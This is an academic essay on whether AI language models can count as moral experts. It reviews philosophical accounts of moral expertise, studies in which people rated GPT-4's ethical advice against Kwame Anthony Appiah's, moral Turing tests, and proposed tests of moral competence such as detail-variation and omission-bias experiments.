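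*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it leaves out first-hand experience. Someone whose own partner once deceived them may grasp what the friend stands to lose in a way that no explanation conveys. An examiner could test a language model for Hills's six abilities by asking it questions, though not for the requirement to judge. But if understanding depends on having lived through something, a model would have trouble however well it explained itself.

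### Four objections to moral experts

Some sceptics hold that there are no objective moral facts, so a moral expert would have nothing to know. Realists reject the premise. Rodríguez-López and Rueda add that subjective judgements can still be better or worse by some standard, as in film criticism, and that experts in economics and genetic counselling also rely on value judgements and skill. Driver holds that expertise needs only some standard of assessment, and that "appropriate" and "inappropriate" could serve if "true" and "false" were unavailable.

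These replies preserve a kind of expertise, but a defender who gives up moral truth can no longer attribute an expert's superiority to greater understanding, because understanding in Hills's sense requires truth. Weak expertise is the easiest kind to defend without moral truth. An expert on astrology can know exactly what a chart implies even though astrology is false, and someone could be equally expert in what Kantian ethics implies for the cheating-partner case.

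Disagreement among the supposed experts is a harder problem. Rodríguez-López and Rueda think critics exaggerate it. Different moral theories often support the same conclusion, some disputes turn out to be about facts, and nearly everyone agrees that causing gratuitous suffering is wrong. Patients whose doctors disagree get another opinion; they don't conclude that medicine has no experts. But Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, observe that if two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, they can have a biopsy done. Two ethicists who disagree about whether the user should speak up have no comparable test. The objection is weak where ethicists agree, but people seldom need an expert there. It counts most against strong expertise, because a Kantian and a consequentialist can agree about what each theory implies and still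 disagree about what to do.

A third objection appeals to ordinary competence. Everyone has to make moral judgements, and on a Kantian view everyone can make them well. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects the argument from disagreement but still denies that moral philosophers are experts. According to Mintz-Woo, Archard's reason is that moral philosophy draws heavily on common-sense morality, which makes it doubtful that philosophers can reach judgements the public cannot. But expertise is comparative, so widespread competence does not rule it out. People with the same starting point can still differ greatly in skill. Almost everyone can add, for example, but some people are much better than others at working out what a set of figures implies.

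Finally, some critics argue that people in a liberal democracy should make up their own minds about how to live, and that a class of moral experts seems to threaten this autonomy. Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that a patient who consults a doctor remains autonomous, and that advice given with reasons leaves the listener free to accept or reject it. They dismiss the fear that people who seek advice will lose the ability to think for themselves, because nobody had produced data to support it. This is a weak defence, since missing data do not show that the fear is unfounded. But the objection still fails, because it concerns how people should use moral experts, and such experts could exist even if people should never take their word without seeing the reasons.

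### How would a layperson recognise one?

People choose a surgeon by qualifications, track record, reputation and other surgeons' opinions. Bina and colleagues explain that these markers work badly in ethics because they presuppose agreement on how to measure success. To judge an adviser's track record, the user would already need to know the right answers. Michael Cholbi has argued that this problem may be impossible to solve.

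Rodríguez-López and Rueda suggest counting how often an adviser answers correctly, or looking at how people who followed the advice are doing. Both suggestions run into the difficulty just described, though the second does so a step later. Suppose an earlier user followed advice to tell a friend about an affair, and the friend left her partner and never spoke to the user again. Whether that advice worked out well is itself a moral question.

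Their other suggestion is better. Laypeople have some moral experience and can often recognise a good argument that they could not have constructed. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, opens with a remark by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who asks for reasons, not credentials, when told that a plan is immoral. Hills also notes that the user only needs someone with the experience and good judgement to be right about this moral question, not about every one. Jones and Schroeter's view that expertise is limited to domains also helps, because a person who has handled a few painful friendships well is easier to find than someone who is wise about all moral matters.

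An observer can also check how an adviser reasons. Schaefer and Savulescu list six capacities of a reliable moral judge: logical competence, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the relevant facts, openness to revising one's views, understanding of other people's points of view, and avoidance of bias. Some of these are fairly easy to test. Bina and colleagues think such a framework could help people identify reliable judges without first agreeing on a moral theory. But it can't guarantee correct verdicts, since a careful reasoner can start from mistaken values.

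### Could an AI assistant qualify?

Having defended human moral experts, Rodríguez-López and Rueda argue that some AI systems could join them:

1. A moral expert knows what people ought to do, or can at least help them see more clearly what they have good moral reasons to do.
2. This takes access to the relevant facts and arguments, and the ability to use them on new problems.
3. An AI assistant could have that access and ability, and could help people in that way.
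4. Such an assistant could therefore be a moral expert.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda's model case is SocrAI, an assistant that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020 and that existed only as a design. SocrAI would question users as Socrates questioned the Athenians. It would supply facts, point out vague concepts and faulty logic, and remind users of their limitations. It might ask how sure the user is of what they saw, and whether they would want to know in the friend's place, but it would not say "you should tell her". Rodríguez-López and Rueda value this neutrality because it leaves the decision to the user and avoids taking sides where experts disagree.

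The journal accepted their article on 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Today's chatbots can question users in a Socratic style, but they also give verdicts, as in the cheating-partner example, so a defence based on SocrAI's neutrality does not automatically apply to them.

Another problem for the argument is that Rodríguez-López and Rueda say moral expertise requires understanding but concede that an AI system may lack it. They set this aside because the system would help users understand even if it understood nothing itself. But a good textbook also helps people understand, and it isn't a moral expert. They could reply that a textbook cannot respond to a new case. That is true, but it makes skill with new cases the test of expertise. They would then have to drop understanding as a requirement or show that this skill amounts to understanding.

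Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, objects that Rodríguez-López and Rueda have not examined whether a machine could have moral expertise. Going by Singer's list, Richter allows that AI may help people gather information, relate it to a moral position and correct their biases. But developers cannot train a moral adviser as they would an image-recognition system, because no agreed set of correct answers exists to train it on. The system will also have moral assumptions that users cannot see. Richter cites research in which recent versions of ChatGPT gave mainly utilitarian answers to dilemmas, and argues that a system whose leaning is hidden from users cannot act as a moral expert.

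Human experts also face the lack of agreed answers, and Richter's own account of expertise does not depend on having them. On this account, an expert is competent at working through moral considerations, for example by testing a principle against counterexamples. A utilitarian might favour withholding costly treatment from elderly people to save money in the health budget. An expert would object that everyone deserves equal respect whatever their age, and ask whether the principle still suits the case. This description does not exclude machines, and Richter accepts that artificial advisers might show some moral competence.

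The point about hidden assumptions is harder to answer, and it applies to SocrAI too. If an assistant asks whether the friend would want to know, but never whether the boyfriend is entitled to explain himself first, it has already given one consideration more weight than the other. Human advisers have leanings too, but a user can often find out that a columnist is a Catholic or a utilitarian and allow for it. Richter's remaining objections are that a flattering assistant offers none of the resistance through which people develop judgement, and that no AI can bear responsibility. These are reasons to be careful about relying on AI advice, but they do not show that the advice is inexpert.

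### Whose expertise does the system have?

MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, shows how a contested moral view gets into a machine. According to Schuster and Kilov, a professional ethicist trained it on cases a doctor might face, such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties were at stake: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. The ethicist then said which response was right overall. The program derived a general procedure that fitted all these verdicts, then applied it to new cases.

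Suppose a competent patient refuses treatment that would save their life. One ethicist might give autonomy priority and accept the refusal, while another might think the doctor should press much harder. MedEthEx needed a single answer for every training case, so it could not learn from both ethicists. At best, it predicted what its trainer would say. Even the list of four duties is open to dispute, and the program could not question it.

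A language model learns from millions of writers, which might seem to solve the problem. Schuster and Kilov discuss the mathematical idea behind this hope, Condorcet's jury theorem. If $n$ people vote independently on a question with two answers, $n$ is odd, and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 101 people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. On a contested moral question, nobody can establish whether the voters are right more or less than half the time, and people who grew up in the same culture do not form their moral views independently. Schuster and Kilov conclude that the wisdom of crowds is useful for labelling pictures but does not extend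 to moral controversies.

They criticise two common methods of post-training, one based on people's ratings of a model's replies and the other on a written constitution, for giving extra influence to a much smaller group than the people who wrote the training text. This influence need not disqualify a model as an expert, since human ethicists also pick up contested views from their teachers. But it undermines any suggestion that a model's verdict is neutral or represents what experts in general think.

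### The cheating partner and the three kinds of expert

An expert analyst faced with the cheating-partner case would distinguish lying to the friend from keeping quiet, and point out that her likely distress is more a reason to choose the moment carefully than to say nothing. They would also work out what different moral theories imply about the case. A language model could in principle do all this better than most people without being an agent. This kind of expertise depends on the quality of the analysis, and a reader can check much of it by asking whether each conclusion follows. Someone who takes Driver's "insight" to mean a state of mind may say that the model only produces what an analyst with insight would write, but this makes little practical difference to a user who wants help seeing the issues.

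An expert judger would give the right verdict on whether to tell the friend, and on similar questions, more often than other people. If only the verdicts count, a system that is not an agent could qualify here too, just as a thermometer can be more accurate than a person's guess. But if judging is an act, as Hills assumes in her account of understanding, a system that doesn't perform that act is not a judger, however often its verdicts are right. Even if only the verdicts count, it would be hard to show that a model qualifies, because contested cases have no agreed answers to check its verdicts against.

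The practitioner's expertise is different because it lies in acting well. Here the user has to act, by finding the right moment, keeping the story from spreading, and staying around afterwards when the friend is angry. A chatbot that only gives advice does none of this. An AI agent with access to the user's messages could write to the friend considerately and in private, and its outward behaviour might be faultless. But Hills, following Kant, distinguishes doing the right thing from doing it for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to protect the business does what is right, but the act has no moral worth. If practical expertise also requires acting for the right reasons, only a moral agent can have it. One could count outward behaviour alone, but a cash register that always gives the right change would partly meet that lower standard.

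## What people's ratings of model advice show about expertise

Much of the evidence cited for moral expertise in language models comes from experiments in which participants rate moral answers without knowing who or what wrote them. In several of these, participants rated a model's answers at least as highly as those of human writers, one of whom was Appiah. The models tested, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old. Newer models may score differently, but that would not settle what a high score is evidence of.

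### The moral Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge questions a hidden computer and a hidden person, and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted it in 2000 by restricting the questions to morality. A machine that passed their moral Turing test would count as morally intelligent by some definitions. But they noticed that a machine might fail because it answered better than people do, which would give it away. They therefore proposed a comparative version, in which the machine passes if judges find its answers at least as moral as the person's.

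Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions on GPT-4, using short written answers instead of a conversation. Of the 299 US adults who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention checks. Each read ten pairs of passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Half of the acts were harmful, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and half only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. One passage in each pair came from GPT-4 and the other from a student in an introductory philosophy course. The researchers chose the best answers from 68 students but took GPT-4's first answer each time.

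Participants first compared the passages on ten measures. On each measure, a participant's score could run from −10, for preferring GPT-4 in all ten pairs, to +10, for always preferring the student. GPT-4 passed this comparative test, with median scores of −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and agreement with the answer, and −1 for trustworthiness, fairness and virtue. Scores for compassion, emotion and bias showed no significant difference.

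The effect size for overall quality, r = 0.64, is large by the usual convention, but it mainly reflects how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4. The typical lean was small, with a median overall score of −1.4. On an average measure, a typical participant chose GPT-4 only one or two more times in ten than they chose the student.

The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. A typical participant was right about seven pairs out of ten, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's passages by their higher quality. Participants themselves most often mentioned word choice and length.

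Expertise is comparative, so it matters whom GPT-4 was compared with. In the experiment, people somewhat preferred its explanations to those of capable beginners in philosophy, mostly on questions that hardly anyone needs an expert to answer, such as those about armed robbery.

### GPT-4 against a professional ethicist

Newspaper advice columns provide harder questions and more experienced advisers to compare with a model. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) selected 50 social dilemmas from ten well-known columns. They showed each of 404 participants one dilemma, with the columnist's reply and ChatGPT's. Participants found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'.

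Terwiesch and Meincke's comparison of GPT-4 with Appiah concentrated on ethics and recruited raters with relevant training. It first appeared in a 2023 working paper. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), the journal article that grew out of that paper, presents the original experiment as a pilot for a larger one. All twenty dilemmas had appeared in the *New York Times* after GPT-4's release, so the model could not simply have memorised Appiah's answers. The researchers gave it one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would not decide the result. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students, and 17 ethics experts (academics and clergy).

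Some raters scored individual replies for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's replies averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48), so a large difference in either direction is unlikely. Other raters saw both replies and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's in 57% of cases overall. Online raters chose it in 59.6% of cases, MBA students in 51.3% and experts in 55.5%. When each group is considered separately, only the online raters' preference was statistically significant.

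With only eleven experts, the study could have missed even a fairly strong expert preference for Appiah. The confidence interval for how often experts choose GPT-4 runs from about a third to three-quarters. The result is therefore weak evidence for the claim that has drawn attention to it, that even trained ethicists see no difference in quality between GPT-4's advice and a leading philosopher's.

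### From "moral experts" to "perceived moral expertise"

Danica Dillion and colleagues made the boldest claim, in a 2024 preprint and a 2025 journal article. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes the preprint's two studies. In one, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than explanations by other participants. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column. They rated GPT-4o's advice higher than Appiah's on every measure except nuance, including moral correctness, trustworthiness and thoughtfulness. The difference in nuance was not significant.

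Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns may date from before GPT-4o's training data ended. The model could therefore have learned from Appiah's own replies to the same letters, which would weaken the comparison.

According to the subtitle of the preprint *Large Language Models as Moral Experts?*, GPT-4o "outperforms" an expert ethicist. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* quotes the preprint's conclusion that models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The journal article is titled *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. "Rivals" is weaker than "outperforms", but the addition of "perceived" is the more important change.

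Someone has perceived expertise if other people take them for an expert, and ratings are direct evidence of that. Ratings are evidence of actual expertise only if the raters can recognise it, an assumption that needs its own defence. Ethics has no agreed measure of success to check the ratings against, so the case for actual expertise depends heavily on that assumption. The new title leaves the assumption out and claims only what the ratings establish.

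### How good are the raters?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgement of crowd workers is more reliable than Appiah's. He told Scientific American that ethical dilemmas seldom have straightforward right answers, and that someone who reads quickly might struggle to accept a reply that Appiah had thought about for a long time.

Some details of the experiments support the idea that people read hastily. Meincke and colleagues excluded responses given less than 20 seconds after a dilemma appeared, which removed 46 of the MBA students' 309 responses, about one in seven. In their larger experiment, the planned attention checks never appeared because of a programming error.

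A simple model shows how much depends on the raters. Let $a$ be the share of dilemmas on which the model's advice really is better than Appiah's, and $q$ the probability that a rater picks the better reply, whichever it is. The share of choices that go to the model is then

$$s = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

In the pilot, $s$ was 0.57. If raters always recognise the better reply, the model's advice was better on 57% of the dilemmas. If they recognise it only 60% of the time, the model's advice was better on 85% of them. If something about the worse reply tends to attract raters, so that they recognise the better one only 40% of the time, the model's advice was better on just 15%. At 50%, raters are in effect guessing, and their choices carry no information about $a$. Nobody knows $q$ for dilemmas like these, and asking more raters of the same kind does not reveal it.

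The ethics experts did not prefer Appiah's advice either, but the sample was too small for this to be a good reply to Marcus. Meincke and colleagues recruited the experts because laypeople might miss subtle flaws in a model's reasoning. Marcus also has no independent test of the advice, since Appiah's long thought is a reason to expect good advice but does not prove that his advice was good. Without such a test, however, the quality of both sets of advice is unknown, so this second reply does not help someone who wants to infer expertise from the ratings.

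Rodríguez-López and Rueda's point about laypeople supports a more promising reply, that raters might be poor moral philosophers and still be decent judges of advice that lays out its reasons. A study could rely on this reply only if it got its raters to examine those reasons. Raters who are asked which advice seems more useful can go by their first impression.

Raters may also score replies higher for agreeing with them. Aharoni and colleagues included participants' agreement with a passage in its overall quality score. This distorts the score little for acts that nearly everyone condemns, but on a disputed question it lowers the score of an adviser who is right where most people are wrong.

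### Length, style and persuasion

Even attentive raters may respond to how advice is written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published response to the experiment on GPT-4 and the students, attributes the model's apparent moral superiority to its style. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, although the researchers had told GPT-4 to keep its answers short. Aharoni and colleagues had acknowledged that length and wording might matter, but argued that style and content are hard to separate because readers work out what a passage means partly from its choice of words. In the answers about the robbery, for example, GPT-4's "a violation of the passerby's right to safety" is more formal than the student's "he hurt an innocent man", but it also names a right that the student's phrase leaves out.

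GPT-4o's advice contained more moral and more positive language than Appiah's. According to The Decoder, this could partly, but not fully, explain why GPT-4o's advice was rated higher.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), an earlier version of which appeared in 2024 as *The Moral Turing Test*, uses a different design and gives mixed evidence on style. Thirty people and two models from the GPT-3.5 family answered 60 scenarios, some of them non-moral. Each answer consisted of a yes-or-no verdict and a justification. Another 230 people guessed whether each answer came from a person or an AI, earning a small payment for every correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

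Raters agreed more with the human answers on non-moral questions, but more with the models' answers on "personal" dilemmas. In these dilemmas, someone has to do harm directly, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. This preference for the models' answers was moderate (Cohen's d of 0.49, or about half a standard deviation). When the researchers analysed the two models separately, the preference was significant only for the newer one, davinci-003.

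Long answers without typing errors made raters suspect an AI, but neither length nor typing errors predicted whether raters agreed with an answer. This is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that people just prefer longer and tidier text. Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers to be shorter and contain typing errors. A new group of raters then showed no preference between the model's answers and people's on personal dilemmas. The researchers take this as a sign that linguistic quality probably matters, but the evidence is weak because the preference for that model had not been statistically significant before the rewriting.

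Their data suggest another explanation for the preference, which has little to do with style. Davinci-003 may have done well partly because it more often gave the verdict that the raters already favoured. On personal dilemmas, it was even less willing than people to endorse sacrificing someone, and raters tended to disagree with answers that used words such as "save" and "lives".

The Wharton researchers tried to remove style as a factor by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah. This makes it less likely that GPT-4 did well because of a typical chatbot manner, but it may also have copied some of Appiah's persuasiveness. Terwiesch told Scientific American that the model had "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah", and that a sufficiently persuasive adviser could also persuade people that its ethical advice is good. Meincke and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, because participants judged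 the substance of the advice and its delivery together.

An early experiment with ChatGPT shows why persuasiveness is a poor sign of correctness. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT produced well-phrased answers both for and against the sacrifice, depending on how they worded the question. At least one of these recommendations must have been wrong. A rater who saw only one answer could not have noticed the contradiction, and might have rated either one highly.

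### Preferring the advice and doubting the adviser

People often like a model's moral answers but have a low opinion of models as moral advisers. At the end of the survey, the participants who had preferred GPT-4's passages to the students' answered questions about AI in general, on scales from 1 to 5. Their willingness to consider asking a chatbot for moral advice averaged 2.38. On average, they rated the likelihood that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62, and the likelihood that one could become conscious at 2.28. Yet they also tended to think that AI systems should be held responsible for the information they share, with an average of 3.52. Aharoni and colleagues did not ask whether GPT-4 was a moral agent, and these answers do not clearly show that participants thought it wasn't.

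Garcia and colleagues found a related pattern that they call an authorship paradox. On personal dilemmas, raters preferred the models' answers overall, but in every type of scenario they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whatever the true source. In effect, they credited people with some of the answers they liked best. The researchers suggest that raters favour humans as their own group, and may see AI as an outsider because they do not regard it as a moral agent. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure raters' views on moral agency.

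*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 758 people, about 94% of them university students. Respondents imagined asking a chatbot for advice on matters such as sexuality, religion and abortion, then rated how intelligent, likeable and lifelike such chatbots were. They also rated the chatbots' perceived agency (how far they seem to act independently and with their own intentions) and perceived morality (how capable they seem of telling right from wrong).

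The study reports standardised coefficients, which give the change in one rating, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in another when the remaining ratings stay the same. Perceived intelligence had a coefficient of 0.20 for perceived morality but only 0.04 for perceived agency, which was not significant. The coefficients for likeability were 0.21 for perceived morality and almost zero for agency. People who find a chatbot clever or pleasant can therefore also think it better at telling right from wrong without thinking it any more independent. However, perceived agency was also associated with perceived morality, with a coefficient of 0.28, and the survey does not show that respondents denied agency to chatbots altogether. Nor can it show what caused what, because it was conducted at a single point in time and respondents did not read any advice.

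The association with likeability is a reason for caution about the other experiments. Liew and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to judgements of unrelated ones. In the experiment with the students' passages, participants' answers to the ten questions about quality tended to be correlated (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this, was 0.82). This would happen if the answers partly reflected a single overall impression, but also if good passages really were better in several respects.

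As with the anonymous letter, raters can prefer the model's advice and doubt that the model is a moral agent without contradicting themselves.

Hiding the source kept prejudice against machines out of participants' assessment of the text, but it also means that their ratings cannot show that people attribute virtue to a machine. When participants chose the "more morally virtuous" responder, only seven of the 286 suspected that anything other than a person had written some of the passages, and more than half thought that undergraduates had written them. They were therefore rating the virtue and trustworthiness of people they imagined. The researchers did not ask for these ratings again after revealing that GPT-4 had written half of the passages.

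In their larger experiment, with 642 participants, Meincke and colleagues showed one group advice from GPT-4 and Appiah with labels and another group the same advice without them. Participants preferred GPT-4's advice in 46.8% of cases with labels and 53.7% without. Since only the labels differed, they account for the gap. It may reflect prejudice, but it may also be reasonable, because a reader who cannot fully check some advice has reason to consider its source, as they would with a reference letter. In either case, ratings of labelled advice combine opinions of the advice and of the adviser.

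A third group chose between a human expert and an AI before seeing any advice, and picked the AI only 27.4% of the time. The share rose to 46.8% among people who had seen the advice, which the researchers attribute mainly to people seeing how good it was. They acknowledge that part of the rise may come from the question, because they asked the third group whom it would rather hear from and the others which advice was more useful.

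### What a rating can measure

Ratings are a good way to measure whether a particular audience finds advice clear, considerate and useful, and whether people would choose it over a columnist's. A good adviser needs these qualities, because people can't use correct advice they don't understand. By this measure, models from 2023 and 2024 did about as well as a leading professional.

Ratings can be evidence that a model is what Driver calls an expert judger only when the raters are themselves reliable, as most people are when judging armed robbery. Using ratings to measure accuracy on the kinds of dilemmas people send to an ethicist assumes that the raters already know the answers, or can at least tell a sound argument from an attractive one.

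The expert analyst's skill is easier to assess. A trained philosopher can check whether a reply overlooks an important consideration or draws a conclusion that does not follow, without first deciding what the letter-writer should do. The Wharton study's expert panel included people who could have done this, but they were asked about usefulness instead. Answers could also be scored against a list of the morally relevant reasons in each case, rather than by how many people like them.

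An expert must also be reliable, and a rating of a single reply cannot establish that. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts could change when the researchers only relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which makes no moral difference. A participant who reads one polished answer cannot know whether different labels would have produced the opposite verdict. Researchers could have people rate many answers to variants of the same question, but the important result would then be the consistency of the answers, which a computer can measure without raters.

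Moral understanding is even harder to assess this way. A passage can show that its source can give a good explanation, one of the abilities on Hills's list. But someone has to present a new case to find out whether the source can apply the same reason to it, and participants in these experiments could not ask follow-up questions. Turing's original test allows such questions, but Aharoni and colleagues left them out to keep the experiment simple and similar to how people use a search engine.

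The ratings offer no evidence of a practitioner's expertise, because no participant saw a model do anything except answer. Participants also had no evidence about whether a model had weighed any options before answering. Aharoni and colleagues doubt that passing the comparative test shows moral intelligence, and they compare GPT-4 to criminal psychopaths, who can also distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. That comparison rests on no more evidence about the model's inner workings than the high ratings do.

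## Whether models answer on the basis of the morally relevant reasons

Two chatbots might both advise a user to tell a friend that her boyfriend is cheating. One might give this advice because the friend is making plans based on a false belief, and the other because advice columns about infidelity usually end that way. The second would give the same advice even if the user added that the friend already knew. People who rate the two replies cannot tell which chatbot based its advice on the friend's false belief.

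In February 2026, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a paper in *Nature* about how to tell such systems apart. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where May teaches philosophy, the paper uses "moral performance" for producing morally appropriate outputs by any process, and "moral competence" for producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Both chatbots perform well on the original question, but only the first is morally competent.

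May told UAB Reporter that the language of "moral expertise" "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for". This point is about missing evidence, and it would apply even if models turned out to be competent. May does not believe current systems are competent, but thinks future ones might be.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, imagine a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Its success would not make it good at mathematics, because it would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number larger. Likewise, a model that predicts popular moral verdicts may have learned what people tend to say without tracking what makes a verdict right.

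Moral competence matters to anyone who will need a model's advice more than once. Haas and colleagues argue that it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well across many cases, for instance if hospitals used the model to help allocate organs for transplant. Freire and colleagues describe a stronger sense of competence, reserved for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and say that current models lack it. No test of written answers could show that a model is competent in this sense. The weaker definition in *Nature* has the advantage that researchers can test whether a model meets it.

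### Three obstacles to a test

The first obstacle is the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning well without doing any. Its training text includes most of the dilemmas that psychologists and philosophers have published, along with commentary on the answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements, which a good imitation would also do.

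Haas and colleagues therefore want cases that models have not seen, designed so that the familiar answer is a poor one. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is genetically his child's half-brother. This could happen if an infertile man's father donates sperm so that the man and his wife can have a child. The description resembles many texts about incest, but nobody has had sex with a relative, and the child's genetic parents are unrelated. A model that condemned the arrangement as incest would be responding to the resemblance, while one that raised the question of what to tell the child would be closer to the considerations that matter.

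Another obstacle is what Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality, which means that many considerations bear on a case and interact. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. Other details, such as the day of the week, make no difference. A single verdict does not reveal which details produced it. Haas and colleagues therefore propose writing each test question with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not, and checking which replacements change the answer. The format should vary too. They cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

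The remaining obstacle is pluralism. UAB Reporter presents it as a fact about morality, which varies between cultures and areas of life, so a test may need local versions. Freire and colleagues present it as a fact about models, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and have no stable one of their own. The two are connected. If a model gives different advice about the boyfriend to users in Stockholm and Riyadh, it may be responding to a relevant difference in what the friend would expect and risk, or it may be telling each user what people there like to hear. Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test can remove this problem, and suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

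### What a variation test would look like

For the cheating-partner case, a researcher would start with a fixed description in which the user saw a friend's boyfriend kissing another woman and asks whether to tell the friend. The researcher would then change one detail at a time.

| Change | Morally relevant? | What the advice should do |
|---|---|---|
| The couple see other people and talk about it openly | Yes | Drop the recommendation to tell her |
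| The user heard about the kiss from an acquaintance and saw nothing | Yes | Become more cautious and suggest checking first |
| The boyfriend has promised to tell her tonight | Yes | Probably suggest waiting a day |
| The kiss happened on a Tuesday, not a Monday | No | Stay the same |
| The user's kitchen smelled of rotten food that morning | No | Stay the same |
| The user asks "should I keep quiet?" instead of "should I tell her?" | No | Stay the same, with "no" in place of "yes" |

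Let $r$ be the share of relevant changes that alter the model's advice, and $i$ the share of irrelevant changes that do. A simple score is

$$D = r - i$$

A model that always recommends telling the friend scores 0, because nothing alters its advice. A model that answers at random also scores about 0, because relevant and irrelevant changes alter its advice equally often. Only a model that responds to the relevant changes and ignores the irrelevant ones scores close to 1. The researcher would also have to check that the advice changes in the right direction, and ask each question several times, since random sampling alone sometimes changes the advice.

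Morally relevant changes to a case need careful wording. Kilov and colleagues point out that test cases usually contain words such as "steal" or "lie", which make the moral issue obvious. If the description mentions an "open relationship", a model could react to the phrase alone. A harder version would say that the friend and her boyfriend tell each other over breakfast about their dates with other people.

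The day of the week is easy to dismiss as morally irrelevant, but some other details are harder to classify. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes dilemmas that vary in the consequences of breaking a rule, the relationships between the people involved, and how vividly the text describes the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. A strict utilitarian would say that it makes no difference in itself whether the person in need is one's sister, while most people think it does. A phrase like "terrified screams" may only make the description more vivid, or it may convey how bad the suffering is. Tests using such variations can show which details a model responds to, but researchers need a moral argument to call the response a mistake.

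### Answering "no" both ways

The last row of the table resembles an experiment that Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder published in 2025. They first reported it in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. In their first study, 285 US adults and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered 22 questions. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to permit medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good.

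On the moral dilemmas, the models preferred doing nothing over acting more strongly than the people did (omission bias). A second study with 474 new participants confirmed this and found that most models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. In the cheating-partner case, such a model might answer "no" to both "should I tell her?" and "should I keep quiet?", so its advice would depend on how the user phrased the question. Both biases appeared again in a third study, which used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole.

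The bias towards answering "no" is the clearer failure of competence. Rewording a question without changing the options doesn't change the reasons for and against each option, so if a model's answer reverses, something else must have caused the reversal. Omission bias is harder to interpret, because on many moral theories doing harm is worse than allowing it.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried to isolate omission bias with 218 pairs of cases. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the model must say whether to have the deer killed. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model must say whether to step in. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in one version and die quickly in the other. Eight models answered "no" to both questions in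 between 6% and 55% of pairs, and larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion.

These rates need some qualification. Lee and colleagues deliberately chose cases on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate was about 30% on those cases but 17% on a random sample from the full pool. Inaction is also always the "no" answer in their design, so the results can't distinguish a bias towards the word "no" from a bias towards inaction. And a person could have a principled reason to answer "no" both times, for example if they think people should neither order an animal's death nor interfere with a friend who has decided on it. Answering "no" both times therefore shows that the outcome did not settle the verdict, which is a problem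 only if the outcome should have settled it.

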